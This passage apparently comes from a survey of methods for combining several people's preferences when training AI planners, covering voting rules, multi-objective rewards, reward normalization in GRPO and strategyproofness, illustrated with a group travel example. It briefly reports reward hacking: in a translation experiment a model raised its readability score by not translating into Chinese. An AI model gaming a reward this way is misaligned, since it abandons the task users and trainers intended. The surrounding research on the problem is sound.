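Two travellers give comfort a weight of 1 and sights a weight of 0.25. The third, a photographer, only wants to avoid famous sights. All three prefer R′ to R, the first two because it is slightly more comfortable and the photographer because it has slightly fewer sights. Yet a Bradley-Terry fit gives sights a weight of about 0.4 and comfort a weight of about 0.1, so R scores higher than R′.

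This happens because most comparisons are between plans that differ a lot. The two travellers rank P above Q and Q above R, and each plan has one fewer sight than the plan ranked above it, so the number of sights alone explains these comparisons well. R and R′ are so similar that ranking them wrongly adds very little to the loss.

Even this small error matters, because GRPO divides score differences by the spread within the group of answers. If the planner wrote only R and R′, their advantages would be +1 and −1 however close their scores were, and training would favour the plan that all three travellers like less.

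Ge and colleagues propose a rule that meets both requirements. It gives each option a Copeland score, which is the number of other options it beats by majority vote. Among the options that some permitted reward can rank first, it puts the one with the highest Copeland score in first place, then fills second place the same way, and so on. It considers only rankings that respect every unanimous preference. This restriction is necessary because no linear rule based on majorities alone satisfies Pareto optimality, as Ge and colleagues also prove. The software can find the ranking quickly by solving a series of small linear programs.

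Ge and colleagues stress that the results are theoretical, and they haven't shown that the rule trains a better model. Dong and colleagues report that Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) satisfied both requirements by reweighting the Bradley-Terry loss, so developers may be able to keep the usual method. Majority consistency also isn't obviously desirable in a small group. If two of three travellers have identical rankings, the rule must adopt their ranking and can ignore the third person completely.

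Dong and colleagues examine how much detail the features should contain. They split the reward model's avoidable error into two parts. The first arises when the features can't distinguish plans that people distinguish, for example when they record the number of sights but not the crowds. The second arises when the features are detailed enough to reveal preference cycles, which no reward can fit. They prove that as the features become more detailed, a lower bound on the first part falls and, under a further mild assumption, a lower bound on the second part rises.

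In experiments on synthetic data and three real sets of preferences, total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. The split alone can't explain this, because a reward with richer features can always ignore the additional detail, so with a perfect fit its total error could not be higher. Limited data or imperfect training presumably accounts for the rest. In practice, a more detailed reward model can reveal disagreement but can't resolve it.

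### Voting over whole policies

Alamdari and colleagues apply voting to policies instead of individual plans. Unlike the paper on like-minded teachers, theirs deals with people who want different things. Each person could in principle rank every possible policy, and a voting rule could combine the rankings, but this is impractical because the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of situations.

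Their solution is to measure the share of possible policies that a person likes less than a given one, instead of counting them. Each policy can be represented as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each situation, and all the possible policies together fill a many-sided solid. A person's satisfaction is a weighted sum of the coordinates, so a flat cut through the solid separates the policies she likes less than a given policy from those she likes more. Her rank for that policy is the share of the solid's volume on the less-liked side. Adding up everyone's ranks gives a Borda count, which doesn't change if anyone's satisfaction scores are doubled.

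Ranks also allow a version of max-min that doesn't compare satisfaction levels. Alamdari and colleagues look for the policy whose lowest rank is highest, which they call max-quantile fairness. They prove that there is always a policy that each person ranks above at least 1/e (about 37 per cent) of all policies, and that no higher guarantee is possible in general. In Du's table, D is again the best choice. With ties counted as half, it beats 62.5 per cent of the other options in the opinion of the person who likes it less, while C beats only 25 per cent by the same measure.

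Another of their rules, the proportional veto core, lets a minority of a third of the group veto about a third of the possible policies. One traveller out of three can therefore rule out a policy if she prefers more than two thirds of the alternatives to it, even when the other two love it.

They tested several rules on a simulated inspection problem with five warehouses, only one of which can be checked at a time. In one version, each of five people cares about a different warehouse. The table shows two measures of how evenly and how well the resulting policies served them, with each person's results rescaled to a range of 0 to 1. A lower Gini index means less inequality, and a higher geometric mean is better.

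| Rule | Gini index | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| Highest total | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Worst-off first | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| Borda count | 0.02 | 0.54 |
| Max-quantile | 0.02 | 0.54 |

With ten people who cared about overlapping sets of warehouses, the differences were smaller. Max-quantile still gave the lowest inequality (0.06), but Borda had a higher geometric mean (0.68, compared with 0.65 for max-quantile).

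The test favours the voting rules. Alamdari and colleagues gave each person a randomly chosen scale, applied the first two rules to the scaled scores, and then removed the scales before measuring the results. If the scales are arbitrary, a developer could remove them before adding the scores, and the highest-total rule might then do much better. If the scales reflect how much each person cares, the voting rules leave out important information.

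Max-quantile is fairly easy to compute once the volumes are known, while some approval rules are intractable in the worst case. Max-quantile suits planning problems with a modest number of situations, not a language model with endless possible conversations. A developer could still use the idea in GRPO by ranking the itineraries sampled for each request, separately for each traveller. An itinerary's rank would then depend on which others were sampled, just as Borda scores depend on clones.

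### Whether votes ignore how much people care

The main weakness of voting is that it ignores how much each person stands to lose. The mountain weekend is worth 0, 10 and 10 points to the three travellers, and the city weekend is worth 6 to each, so the mountain wins by two votes to one. The traveller who cannot hike has the most to lose, but her vote counts the same as the others'.

Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a similar case in which a chatbot advises school students on university admissions. Most users come from high-income families and slightly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students. Poorer students badly need that information, but the reward model learns from the pooled comparisons to leave it out. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when each comparison records only which option a person likes better, no method can always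 recover the ranking by average satisfaction, however much data it has.

A rule that responds to the intensity of preferences, such as adding satisfaction scores, gives the most influence to the people with the most extreme preferences, which could be dangerous if those preferences are fanatical. With ballots, a traveller can't gain influence by rating every plan 0 or 10, although she may still gain by misreporting the order in which she prefers them.

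A vote can also use a rule other than majority rule. Under the proportional veto core, the traveller who cannot hike could block the mountain if she prefers most of the possible weekends to it, without anyone having to measure her loss. If the mountain and the city were the only options, her third of the veto power would not be enough to block the mountain, so a developer would have to exclude plans she can't take part in before holding the vote.

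Gölz and colleagues measure how much average satisfaction can be lost when a policy is chosen by vote. Their measure, distortion, is the highest average satisfaction any policy could achieve divided by the average the chosen policy achieves, in the worst case. A distortion of 2 means the method may deliver only half of what was possible. When ballots contain no errors, voting methods do poorly on this measure, and the Borda count's distortion is infinite.

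But real choices are noisy, and the noise contains information. Someone who barely cares chooses almost at random, while someone who cares a lot chooses consistently. Gölz and colleagues assume that satisfaction runs from 0 to 1 and that a person prefers X to Y with probability

1 ÷ (1 + exp(−β(*u*(X) − *u*(Y))))

where β measures how consistent people are. At β = 5, a person chooses correctly 62 per cent of the time when the plans differ by 0.1 and 99 per cent of the time when they differ by 1. If each person makes only one comparison, no voting rule can guarantee a distortion below

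(β ÷ 2) × (1 + exp(−β)) ÷ (1 − exp(−β))

At β = 5, this is about 2.5. Maximal lotteries achieve exactly this figure. Borda does worse, with a proven upper limit equal to the square of the figure, about 6.4.

A numerical version of their proof shows where the loss comes from. Suppose a fifth of the people get 1 from one special plan and 0 from every other. The rest get 0 from the special plan and 0.1 from every other. The special plan has an average satisfaction of 0.20, and the others have 0.08. At β = 5, the minority almost always votes for the special plan, but the majority votes against it only 62 per cent of the time, so it wins almost exactly half of its comparisons overall. A rule that uses only the vote totals can't distinguish it from the rest, and if there are many plans, the rule will probably choose one with 40 per cent of its average satisfaction.

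Voters in the minority can't show through their votes that they care ten times as much, because a person can't choose a plan more than 100 per cent of the time. For the same reason, the guarantee gets worse as β rises and people become more consistent.

Ordinary RLHF can do much worse than Borda, since training usually keeps the policy close to the original model. If the original model rarely writes the plans that annotators compared most often, the policy has to choose among plans whose rewards are poorly estimated. Gölz and colleagues show that the distortion can then grow exponentially with β, while Nash learning keeps its guarantee.

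These are worst cases, and the usual loss may be much smaller. *Addressing the alignment problem in transportation policy making* (Yan, Dai and Nie, 2025) simulated a referendum in which language models voted on behalf of communities in Chicago and Houston on 27 combinations of bus fares, sales taxes and driver fees. The winning policies were broadly similar to those chosen using a conventional model of travellers' utility, except that the votes went more strongly against taxes. However, the language models were given that model's estimates before voting, so some agreement was to be expected, and no real residents took part.

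A small group can avoid part of the loss, because the planner has each traveller's answers separately. It could ask each traveller for many comparisons and estimate how strongly each one feels, instead of relying on pooled totals. But this works only if travellers with equally strong preferences answer equally consistently. A traveller who finds it hard to make up her mind would appear to care less, so her preferences would count for less.

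## Keeping several rewards and leaving the trade-off to the people affected

Even if a developer knew exactly how strongly each traveller felt, somebody would still have to decide how much each person's feelings count. An overall score, a weighted sum, the max-min rule and a vote all build that decision into training. Supporters of the fifth view object that no fact settles how much each person should count, so a planner shouldn't learn one answer as if it were correct. They want the system to find out what each person wants and which plans are possible, and then let the people affected choose.

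### Rewards that stay separate

This approach is based on multi-objective reinforcement learning, in which the reward is a vector (a list of numbers) instead of a single number. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, describe how each stakeholder could have one entry in the list. In Du's table, C then has the reward (1, 9) and D has (4, 4), and nobody adds the entries or takes the lower one.

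One plan Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. The plans that no other plan dominates make up the Pareto set. In Du's table, only C and D belong to it, so You and Other don't need to discuss the other three plans. Ruling them out doesn't require comparing You's points with Other's, and doubling one person's ratings wouldn't change the result.

A developer can train a separate policy for each trade-off, or a single policy that takes the weights as an input. To train the single policy, the software draws a set of weights for each training example and adjusts the policy to do well by those weights. Training favours C when You's weight is 0.3 and D when it is 0.7, and the policy can learn both responses because it receives the weights as input. Users can later change the weights without retraining the planner.

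For very large models, Vamplew and colleagues point to a method by Rame and colleagues that needs less computation. It trains one copy of the model for each objective, then blends the copies' parameters in whatever proportions the users want. For weekend trips, a developer could train one copy for quiet, one for step-free routes and one for famous sights, and reuse them for every group, since training a copy for each traveller would rarely be practical.

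Adjustable weights can't reach every plan in the Pareto set, just as no fixed weights could pick the balanced plan from (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). *Provably Small Portfolios for Multiobjective Optimization with Application to Subsidized Facility Location* (2025) gives a more extreme example with infinitely many Pareto-optimal options, where one of the two at the ends is optimal whatever the weights. A planner that relies on adjustable weights could therefore offer two lopsided weekends and never show the compromise.

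Tossing a coin between the lopsided weekends gives each person 5 points on average, which is more than the balanced plan's 4. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise reports that mixing policies by chance can be fairer than any single fixed policy. But on a single trip, somebody gets 0. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, distinguish two ways of scoring such a mixture. The first averages each person's results and then applies the rule, which suits a policy that people use many times. The second applies the rule to each outcome and then averages, which suits a policy used once. Under max-min, the coin toss scores 5 the first way and 0 the second, and the balanced plan scores 4 both ways.

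### Learning what each person values

*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes three separate tasks: identifying which values matter in a situation, estimating how much each person cares about them, and combining the results. Its method learns each person's priorities individually, from behaviour and from comparisons, but does not combine them. Values often go together, which makes priorities harder to learn. If the quiet hotels are also the cheap ones, a traveller's bookings don't show whether she wants quiet or to save money.

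Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, extend the idea to larger populations. They assume that people largely agree on what a value such as safety means but disagree on how much it matters. Each simulated person compares pairs of behaviours, judging which is safer, for example, and which they prefer overall. The software learns a shared reward for safety from the safety judgements, and uses the overall preferences to group people who weight the values similarly. One policy with adjustable weights then serves all the groups. As the policy learns, the simulated people keep comparing the new behaviours it produces.

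They tested this in two small simulated worlds. One had 15 people with five different sets of priorities among them for firefighters, and the other had 28 people with 14 sets among them for a self-driving car. The table shows the share of new comparisons that each method predicted correctly and the largest loss, which is the number of reward points by which the policies fell short of the best known ones for the worst-served set of weights.

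| Method | Predicted, firefighters | Largest loss, firefighters | Predicted, car | Largest loss, car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups, no further questions | 91.5% | 46.7 | 77.1% | 18.6 |
| Further questions, no learned groups | 92.2% | 1.2 | 89.0% | 1.8 |
| Groups and further questions | 96.8% | 0.2 | 90.8% | 1.5 |

The firefighter result in the first row is the most useful for a developer. The learned rewards predicted 91.5 per cent of people's comparisons, yet Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues call the resulting policies incompetent, because the rewards were wrong about situations that the policies reached but the original data didn't cover. So a model that predicts travellers' choices well may still be a poor guide for planning. Grouping people is also a problem, because a traveller with unusual priorities could be given somebody else's weights. In the car world, the best method found only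 four to six groups for 14 sets of priorities.

The weights can also come from direct questions. *MORAL* (Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues, 2022) first learns a reward from each expert's demonstrations. It then shows somebody pairs of outcomes and asks which is better, choosing pairs for which either answer would rule out many of the remaining possible weights. In a simulated emergency, an agent had to fight a fire and lead six people to safety. After 10 answers it saved everyone, though its firefighting suffered somewhat, and after 25 it closely matched the stated priorities. Ten questions would be a reasonable number to ask a traveller. But all the answers in this test came from one fixed set of priorities. The photographer and the sightseer would answer differently, and averaging the weights their answers imply would be another aggregation rule.

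### Sets of rewards that match the disagreement

A developer who trains a planner for the general public often has only pooled votes, with no record of who cast which. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) use such votes to learn several rewards, each with a share of the total weight. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers, the combined share of the rewards that rank the first answer higher equals the share of people who prefer it. For the three travellers whose majorities formed a cycle, giving each traveller's ranking its own reward with a one-third share reproduces every two-to-one vote, which no single reward can do.

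Halpern and colleagues prove that finding a perfectly calibrated set is NP-hard. Even for a single prompt, no known method is fast in general when there are many possible answers. An approximate set can be small, however. If a developer accepts an average squared gap of ε between the two shares, a number of rewards proportional to 1/ε is enough, however many people voted. In practice, Halpern and colleagues train the first reward on the vote shares, train each further reward on what the earlier ones got wrong, and readjust the shares each time.

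The experiments used four datasets, three with human ratings and one with ratings from other reward models. Two to four rewards matched the votes on new prompts more closely than any single reward could, and the gains levelled off at about six rewards. This is a weak comparison, because the single reward amounts to a prediction that everyone agrees with the majority. If 60 per cent of people prefer X, it predicts 100 per cent, so its squared error is 0.4², or 0.16. A Bradley-Terry reward can give X a 60 per cent chance of being preferred and have no error on that pair, although a planner trained to maximize that reward would still favour X every time.

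Matching the vote split on every pair can also miss a compromise. Suppose two travellers rank three plans in opposite orders. Both put the same plan in the middle, but every pair splits one to one whichever plan that is, so the votes don't show which plan is the compromise. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that how people would choose from a longer list can't be inferred from pairwise votes.

They suggest three ways to use the finished set of rewards. The system can show an answer for each reward (or merge the answers into one), let the user choose a reward, or draw one at random, weighted by its share. All three could work for a private question to a chatbot. On the Fuzhou trip, letting "the user" choose leaves open which traveller gets to choose, and a random draw plans the whole weekend around one traveller's preferences.

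### Agreement instead of a formula

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that combined preferences are the wrong target for an AI system that serves several people. Preferences are often incomplete, they change with circumstances, and utility theory can't justify comparing them across people. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that systems follow standards that the people affected have negotiated and that a developer could justify to each of them on grounds nobody could reasonably reject. This is a form of contractualism, the view that moral rules get their authority from fair agreement.

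Before the Fuzhou trip, for example, the travellers could agree that nobody sits out a whole day, that nobody goes over budget and that each of them picks one stop. They wouldn't have to agree on how to trade quiet against sightseeing, and the planner would have a few rules to follow instead of a complete table of preferences. Such rules can also override a majority. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might still have a veto even if most users want a chatbot to reproduce copyrighted stories.

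Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a single reward can be adequate in narrow settings such as travel planning. Their example is about one person balancing her own values, such as cost and comfort, without facing a sharp dilemma. It does not cover conflicts between travellers, such as a mountain weekend that leaves one of three at the hotel.

If the parties can't agree, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say, they can use separate systems where their choices barely affect each other, much as the travellers could split up for an afternoon. They add that people usually have reason to agree on at least some minimum standards, and suggest that a system could follow norms that people *would* agree on. This last suggestion brings back the original problem, because a planner that predicts an agreement needs a theory of bargaining, and the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions can predict different agreements.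 *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025), which looks for approximations to such agreements that use few resources, assumes that the agreements aim at "mutual benefit", measured by preferences or welfare and perhaps aggregated in some unusual way.

An actual discussion doesn't need a prediction, and it can change what people want, as when a simulated traveller in *GroupTravelBench* accepts a compromise. In *A Gamified Framework for Conflict-Driven Design*, Gao (2025) built a city-planning game that could support such discussions. Each software player represents a stakeholder with its own reward, and a person can take over any player's decisions. In a simulation of Tatsumi, a district of Tokyo, trained players reached an average total score of 452.1, against 357.3 for random play, which is a weak baseline. Greenery and flood resistance improved, while vitality and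 density fell. Although each stakeholder has a separate reward, Gao still uses their sum to judge which outcome is better.

### Choosing from the menu

People on one trip need one plan, however the planner presents the options. You prefers D and Other prefers C, so a vote between them is tied. Vamplew and colleagues concede that consultation takes time and that voting has well-known problems. But leaving the choice to people lets them make deals that a reward formula doesn't contain. Other could pay for You's dinner in return for C, or accept D in return for choosing the next trip. If they still disagree, they need a tie-break, which is an aggregation rule just as the sum is.

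Larger groups also have longer lists of plans to choose from. Suppose a planner writes 64 plans and the travellers' scores are independent of one another. On average, the Pareto set contains about 5 plans for two travellers, 12 for three and 55 for eight, so eight people would gain very little from dropping the dominated plans. The list would be shorter if their tastes were similar and longer if they were opposed. Few groups would read 55 itineraries, and faster software helps only with computing them. *C-MORL* (2024) has a running time that grows in proportion to the number of objectives, and it handled a test with nine objectives on which two other methods exceeded the time limit.

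*Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Fairness Guarantees using Lorenz Dominance* (Michailidis, Röpke and colleagues, 2024) shortens the menu by removing unequal plans. The method sorts each plan's scores from lowest to highest and compares the running totals. A plan worth (8, 0) has running totals of 0 and 8, while one worth (5, 3) has 3 and 8, so the second Lorenz-dominates the first, and the first is removed. Michailidis and colleagues used the method to plan transport networks in Xi'an and Amsterdam, with a setting that lets decision-makers relax the fairness requirement. The method assumes that people's scores are comparable and that a more equal split of the same total is better. These assumptions are already part of an aggregation rule. The method also keeps both C and D, because C's running totals are 1 and 10 and D's are 4 and 8, so neither dominates the other.

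Kim and colleagues look for a small portfolio of policies in which, for every power mean from the average to the minimum, at least one policy achieves a chosen fraction of the best possible value. Their upper limit on the portfolio's size depends on that fraction and on the ratio of the highest to the lowest possible reward, but not on the number of stakeholders. In a public-health example, the method produced three policies with the fraction set at 60 per cent. Because D achieves at least 80 per cent of the best value under all these power means, the same setting would reduce Du's table to D alone, and Other would never see C.

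Another way to keep the menu short is to give the vector an entry for each quality of a plan, such as quiet or cost, instead of one for each person. Each traveller then has her own weights over the same few qualities. Vamplew and colleagues outlined such a system but knew of no one who had built one.

Whoever makes the final choice has a great deal of power, even when there are few options. *First-See-Then-Design* (2026) describes a decision-maker or social planner selecting from the Pareto front, the trade-offs that the Pareto set makes possible. On the Fuzhou trip, that person may be the traveller who books the tickets, and a small change in the weights can change the plan. A judge model's overall score also includes such a choice, but the travellers can't see it. With separate rewards, they can see what each of them would give up under each option, and they can agree on how to choose before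 the planner shows them any options.

### What the planner trains on

GRPO still needs a single number for each plan. When the planner has adjustable weights, the weights drawn for each training example combine the rewards into that number, so the developer chooses how often each set of weights comes up instead of fixing one set. This choice is less restrictive, but it still favours some trade-offs over others, because the planner will probably be worse at those that rarely came up in training.

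Some of the most useful training doesn't require weighting one person's preferences against another's. Even the best planner that Zheng and colleagues trained missed most of the travellers' preferences, and a developer can reward a planner for recording more of them without deciding whose matter most. Until planners improve at this, their menus of options will also be unreliable. If a planner misses what Other likes about C and estimates Other's score as 3 instead of 9, C's scores become (1, 3) and D dominates it. The planner then drops Other's favourite option before anyone can discuss it.

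## Whether satisfaction can be compared across people and honestly reported

Suppose the planner correctly records that Other rates C at 9 and You rates it at 1. That doesn't establish that Other would enjoy C more, because Other may give high ratings more freely. An interpersonal comparison is a claim that one person gains more, or is better off, than another. Adding satisfaction scores requires comparing gains, the max-min rule requires comparing how well off people are, and counting ballots requires neither comparison. But all three methods depend on people reporting their preferences truthfully, even when a false report would get them a better weekend.

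### Which changes of scale matter

Converting a temperature from Celsius to Fahrenheit changes the number but not the temperature. Economists classify satisfaction scores by which changes leave their meaning intact in the same way. If nothing links You's scale to Other's, doubling all of You's ratings should be equally harmless, but it changes the option with the highest sum from C to D.

Each rule's choice stays the same under some changes to the ratings but not others. Adding 5 to all of You's ratings leaves C ahead in the sum, by 15 to 13, but switches max-min from D to C, because the lower rating is now 6 for C and 4 for D. Replacing everyone's ratings with their cube roots leaves max-min at D but switches the sum from C to D, by 3.17 to 3.08. The Nash product, with both fallbacks at 0, picks D even if You's ratings are multiplied by 10.

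Four works established which rules suit which kinds of score: Sen's *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970), *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice* (1977) by Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers, *The Nash Social Welfare Function* (1979) by Mamoru Kaneko and Kenjiro Nakamura, and *Interpersonal Comparability and Social Choice Theory* (1980) by Kevin Roberts. Their conditions differ slightly. The table assumes at least three plans and a rule that meets these, which resemble the conditions in Arrow's theorem:

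- The rule turns every possible combination of scores into a complete and transitive group ranking.
- If everyone scores two plans equally, the group is indifferent. If someone scores X above Y and nobody scores it below, the group ranks X higher.
- The group's ranking of two plans depends only on people's scores for those two plans.
- Swapping two people's scores doesn't change the ranking (anonymity). The first row doesn't need this condition.

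| Harmless changes | What people can compare | Rules that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply each person's scores by her own positive number and add her own constant | Nothing | Only dictatorships (Sen) |
| Multiply everyone's scores by the same positive number and add a separate constant for each person | Gains and losses | Only the sum (d'Aspremont and Gevers) |
| Apply the same increasing function to everyone's scores | Levels | Only leximin, given two further conditions (d'Aspremont and Gevers) |
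| Multiply everyone's scores by the same positive number and add the same constant | Gains, losses and levels | The sum, leximin, mixtures of the average and the minimum, and others (Roberts) |
| Multiply each person's scores by her own positive number, keeping zero fixed | Percentage gains over zero | Only the Nash product, given continuity (Kaneko and Nakamura) |

The further conditions for leximin are that people unaffected by a choice have no influence on it, and that the rule doesn't always side with the best-off. Plain max-min is missing from the table because it ignores improvements for anyone but the worst-off, which breaks the second condition in the list. The Nash product requires all scores to be above zero, and Kaneko and Nakamura set zero at an outcome that is among the worst imaginable for everyone.

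Sen's result in the first row means that the developer can't avoid dictatorship just by measuring how strongly each traveller feels relative to her other preferences. The developer also needs some way to compare one traveller's scale with another's.

The link between the two people's scales can be rough. Moving from D to C takes 3 points from You and gives Other 5, so C has the higher sum as long as a point for You is worth less than 5/3 of a point for Other. A group that can't decide whether that ratio is 0.8 or 1.5 can still agree on C, though not if the ratio might be 2. Sen called this partial comparability. It fits ordinary judgements, since most people would accept that a weekend stuck in the hotel is worse for one traveller than a crowded market is for another, without being able to say how much worse.

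### Giving everyone the same range

A developer who doesn't know even roughly how different people's satisfaction compares can impose a common scale. One method, which economists call relative utilitarianism, rescales each person's ratings so that her worst plan scores 0 and her best scores 1, then adds up the scores for each plan. It can be derived from several sets of axioms, and *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) builds on the best-known set, by Dhillon and Mertens (1999).

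In Du's table, You's ratings run from 0 to 4 and Other's from 2 to 9. After both are stretched to run from 0 to 1, C is worth 0.25 to You and 1 to Other, for a total of 1.25. D is worth 1 to You and 2/7 to Other, for a total of 1.286, so D narrowly wins. The stretching is equivalent to giving You a weight of 7/11, or 0.636, which is just above the 0.625 at which D overtakes C.

Harsanyi's theorem supports adding people's utilities but doesn't identify the weights, as *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) notes. Relative utilitarianism fills this gap by setting the weights so that going from worst to best counts equally for everybody. That is a reasonable way to give people equal influence but a poor measure of what they stand to gain. Suppose one traveller rates a quiet hotel 8 and a busy one 7, while another rates them 0 and 10. Stretching both travellers' ratings to the same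 range makes the hotels tie, although the first traveller barely cares which one is chosen.

The stretched scores also depend on which plans are on the list. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) credits Arrow with noticing that adding or removing a plan nobody should choose can change the result. For example, D dominates B and E. If the planner drops those two, Other's lowest rating is the 4 it gave D, so D is worth 0 to Other and C wins by 1.25 to 1.

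Dhillon and Mertens avoid this by assuming that the list already includes the best and worst that could happen to each person. Their axioms require only that a plan makes no difference if it is redundant, meaning that everybody finds it exactly as good as some lottery over the other plans. Such a plan can't be anyone's new best or worst. For a weekend trip, however, the worst that could happen may be a serious accident. All the realistic plans would then score close to 1, and the choice between them would depend on how bad an accident each traveller imagined. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* points out that Dhillon and Mertens also leave out cases in which two people have identical or exactly opposite preferences, and the photographer's and the sightseer's preferences may be close to opposite.

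Another common method scales each person's scores to add up to 1. *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) describes this as the standard assumption in much research on dividing goods. This method gives You a weight of 0.656, so D wins again.

### Rescaling during training

A developer can also rescale people's scores by accident. Suppose each traveller's satisfaction is a separate reward and the developer adds the rewards before applying GRPO. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, show that the reward with the largest spread tends to dominate. For a large group of answers, the correlation between reward *i* and the advantage is

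(σᵢ² + sum of reward *i*'s covariances with the other rewards) ÷ (σ × σᵢ)

where σᵢ is the standard deviation of reward *i* and σ that of the total. In Du's table, You's ratings have a standard deviation of 1.6 and Other's have 2.56. The advantage therefore has a correlation of 0.79 with Other's ratings and only 0.19 with You's, although the developer gave both people a weight of 1.

MO-GRPO subtracts each reward's average and divides by its standard deviation before adding the rewards together. Both correlations become 0.52, and multiplying anyone's ratings by ten no longer changes the order of the plans. Du's C still beats D, by 1.12 to 1.05, because You's effective weight rises only to 0.615, just under the threshold. But the weights now depend on which plans the model writes. If the model had not written A, You's effective weight would be 0.69 and D would win by 0.87 to 0.31.

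In translation experiments, the correction helped a great deal. Ichihara and colleagues rewarded small models for both accuracy and readability. Under ordinary GRPO, one model raised its readability score by failing to translate into Chinese in 68.7 per cent of cases. The rate was 14.7 per cent before training and 5.6 per cent with MO-GRPO. The two methods were much closer after the researchers added a penalty for answers in the wrong language. A version that fixed each reward's average and spread in advance did nearly as well as MO-GRPO, so the benefit came from using a sensible scale rather than from recalculating it for every group of answers.

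In a test with two conflicting rewards, one favouring long answers and the other penalizing deviation from a target length, MO-GRPO left both close to their starting values. Ichihara and colleagues consider this the right outcome when both rewards matter. If the rewards represented travellers with opposite tastes, the planner could learn very little. Ichihara and colleagues also acknowledge that equal weights are a problem when some objectives should have priority.

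*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) standardizes each reward separately for a different reason. Suppose the model writes two plans, one of which meets neither of two travellers' needs. With a single combined reward, GRPO gives the other plan the same advantage whether it meets one need or both. Standardizing the rewards separately gives that plan twice the advantage if it meets both needs as it would get for meeting one. A final step rescales the advantages across the whole batch so they don't grow with the number of rewards. *What to Edit Next* (2026) uses the same approach with five rewards as a routine part of training, and *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) calls GDPO the state of the art for handling several rewards without assigning credit to individual turns in a conversation.

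This default can be harmful when a developer has chosen the weights deliberately. *BalCapRL* (2026) proves that separate standardization can treat two answers differently even if their weighted sums are equal. The paper presents this as an advantage because it preserves more information, but training then no longer follows the weighted sum.

The effect can be large for yes-or-no needs. If a share *p* of the plans meets such a need, the standard deviation is √(*p*(1 − *p*)). Dividing by it gives an effective weight of about 4.6 to a need that 5 per cent of plans meet, and 2 to a need that half of them meet. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) derives the same figures for training on questions of different difficulty. As the planner improves, a traveller's weight would fall until half the plans met her need, then rise.

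Developers have several remedies:

- *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) measures each reward's average and spread before training and then freezes them, so the weights stay put.
- *PersonalPlan* (2026) standardizes the softer rewards but leaves the penalty for breaking a hard rule at full size.
- Liu and colleagues found that a model may chase an easy reward whatever its weight, so they let the easy reward count only once a more important one passes a threshold. On the Fuzzhou trip, the photographer's quiet could count only in plans that need no hiking.

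*Plan-R1* (2025), which trains a planner for vehicle trajectories, warns that dividing rewards by their spread can distort training when a reward's size expresses its priority. This warning applies to travellers' weights, which also express priority through the size of the reward.

### Gaining from a false report

People have a reason to exaggerate what they stand to gain under the sum, and to exaggerate their misery under max-min. You prefers D to C, and can make the sum pick D by reporting 10 for it instead of 4, which raises D's total to 14. Under max-min, D would win anyway, so Other has the reason to lie. If Other reports 0 for every plan except C, those plans all have a lowest rating of 0, and C wins with a lowest rating of 1.

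Stretching the ratings to a common range doesn't prevent this, since Other's false report would still make C win, by 1.25 to 1. Ballots are vulnerable to false reports too. If Other ranks the plans C, A, E, B, D, moving D to last place from a tie for second, C wins the Borda count with 5 points and D gets 3.5.

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem (Gibbard 1973; Satterthwaite 1975) shows that incentives to misreport are almost unavoidable. A rule is strategyproof if nobody can ever do better by misreporting. The theorem covers rules that accept any combination of rankings and always pick a single plan. If such a rule is strategyproof and at least three plans can win, it is a dictatorship, in which one fixed person always gets her favourite of those plans. Gibbard's version also covers procedures that collect ratings or any other kind of message.

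If the group draws one traveller at random and lets her choose, nobody gains by lying, but a compromise that everyone ranks second would never win.

Dai and Fleisig consider strategyproofness less pressing in RLHF because there are very many possible answers and the result is a scoring rule, not a single winner. This is plausible for an annotator who compares a few answers among thousands and will never see most of what the model writes, but much less so for three people who will share one weekend and can guess what the others want.

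### The price of honesty

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that people can manipulate both MaxMin-RLHF and a method that maximizes average satisfaction. In a travel version of one of its examples, the first traveller cares only about quiet and the second only about sights. Plan *a* offers ½ of each, and plan *b* offers ¾ of quiet and no sights. With honest reports, *a* wins because its total satisfaction is 1, compared with ¾ for *b*. If the first traveller claims to dislike sights as much as she likes quiet, the two travellers' reported weights on sights cancel out, and *b* wins by ¾ to ½. Her actual satisfaction rises from ½ to ¾, and the second traveller's falls from ½ to 0.

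They also prove that no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/*k* of the best achievable average satisfaction for *k* people, or one third for three travellers. The proof uses a version of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, under which a strategyproof method either obeys one person or chooses between two fixed options. The others may hate what that person likes, and both fixed options may be worthless to everyone. This is a worst case, and many groups would lose far less.

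To do better, Kleine Buening and colleagues restrict the problem to rewards that are weighted sums of known features, such as quiet and sights. They combine people's weights by taking the median for each feature. If three travellers give quiet weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, the median is 0.3, and it stays 0.3 even if the third traveller claims 5. The software has to estimate the weights from comparisons, so it scores each plan using the plausible medians that give it the lowest reward. A small incentive to lie remains, but it shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of comparisons each person makes, provided the comparisons cover the full range of possible plans.

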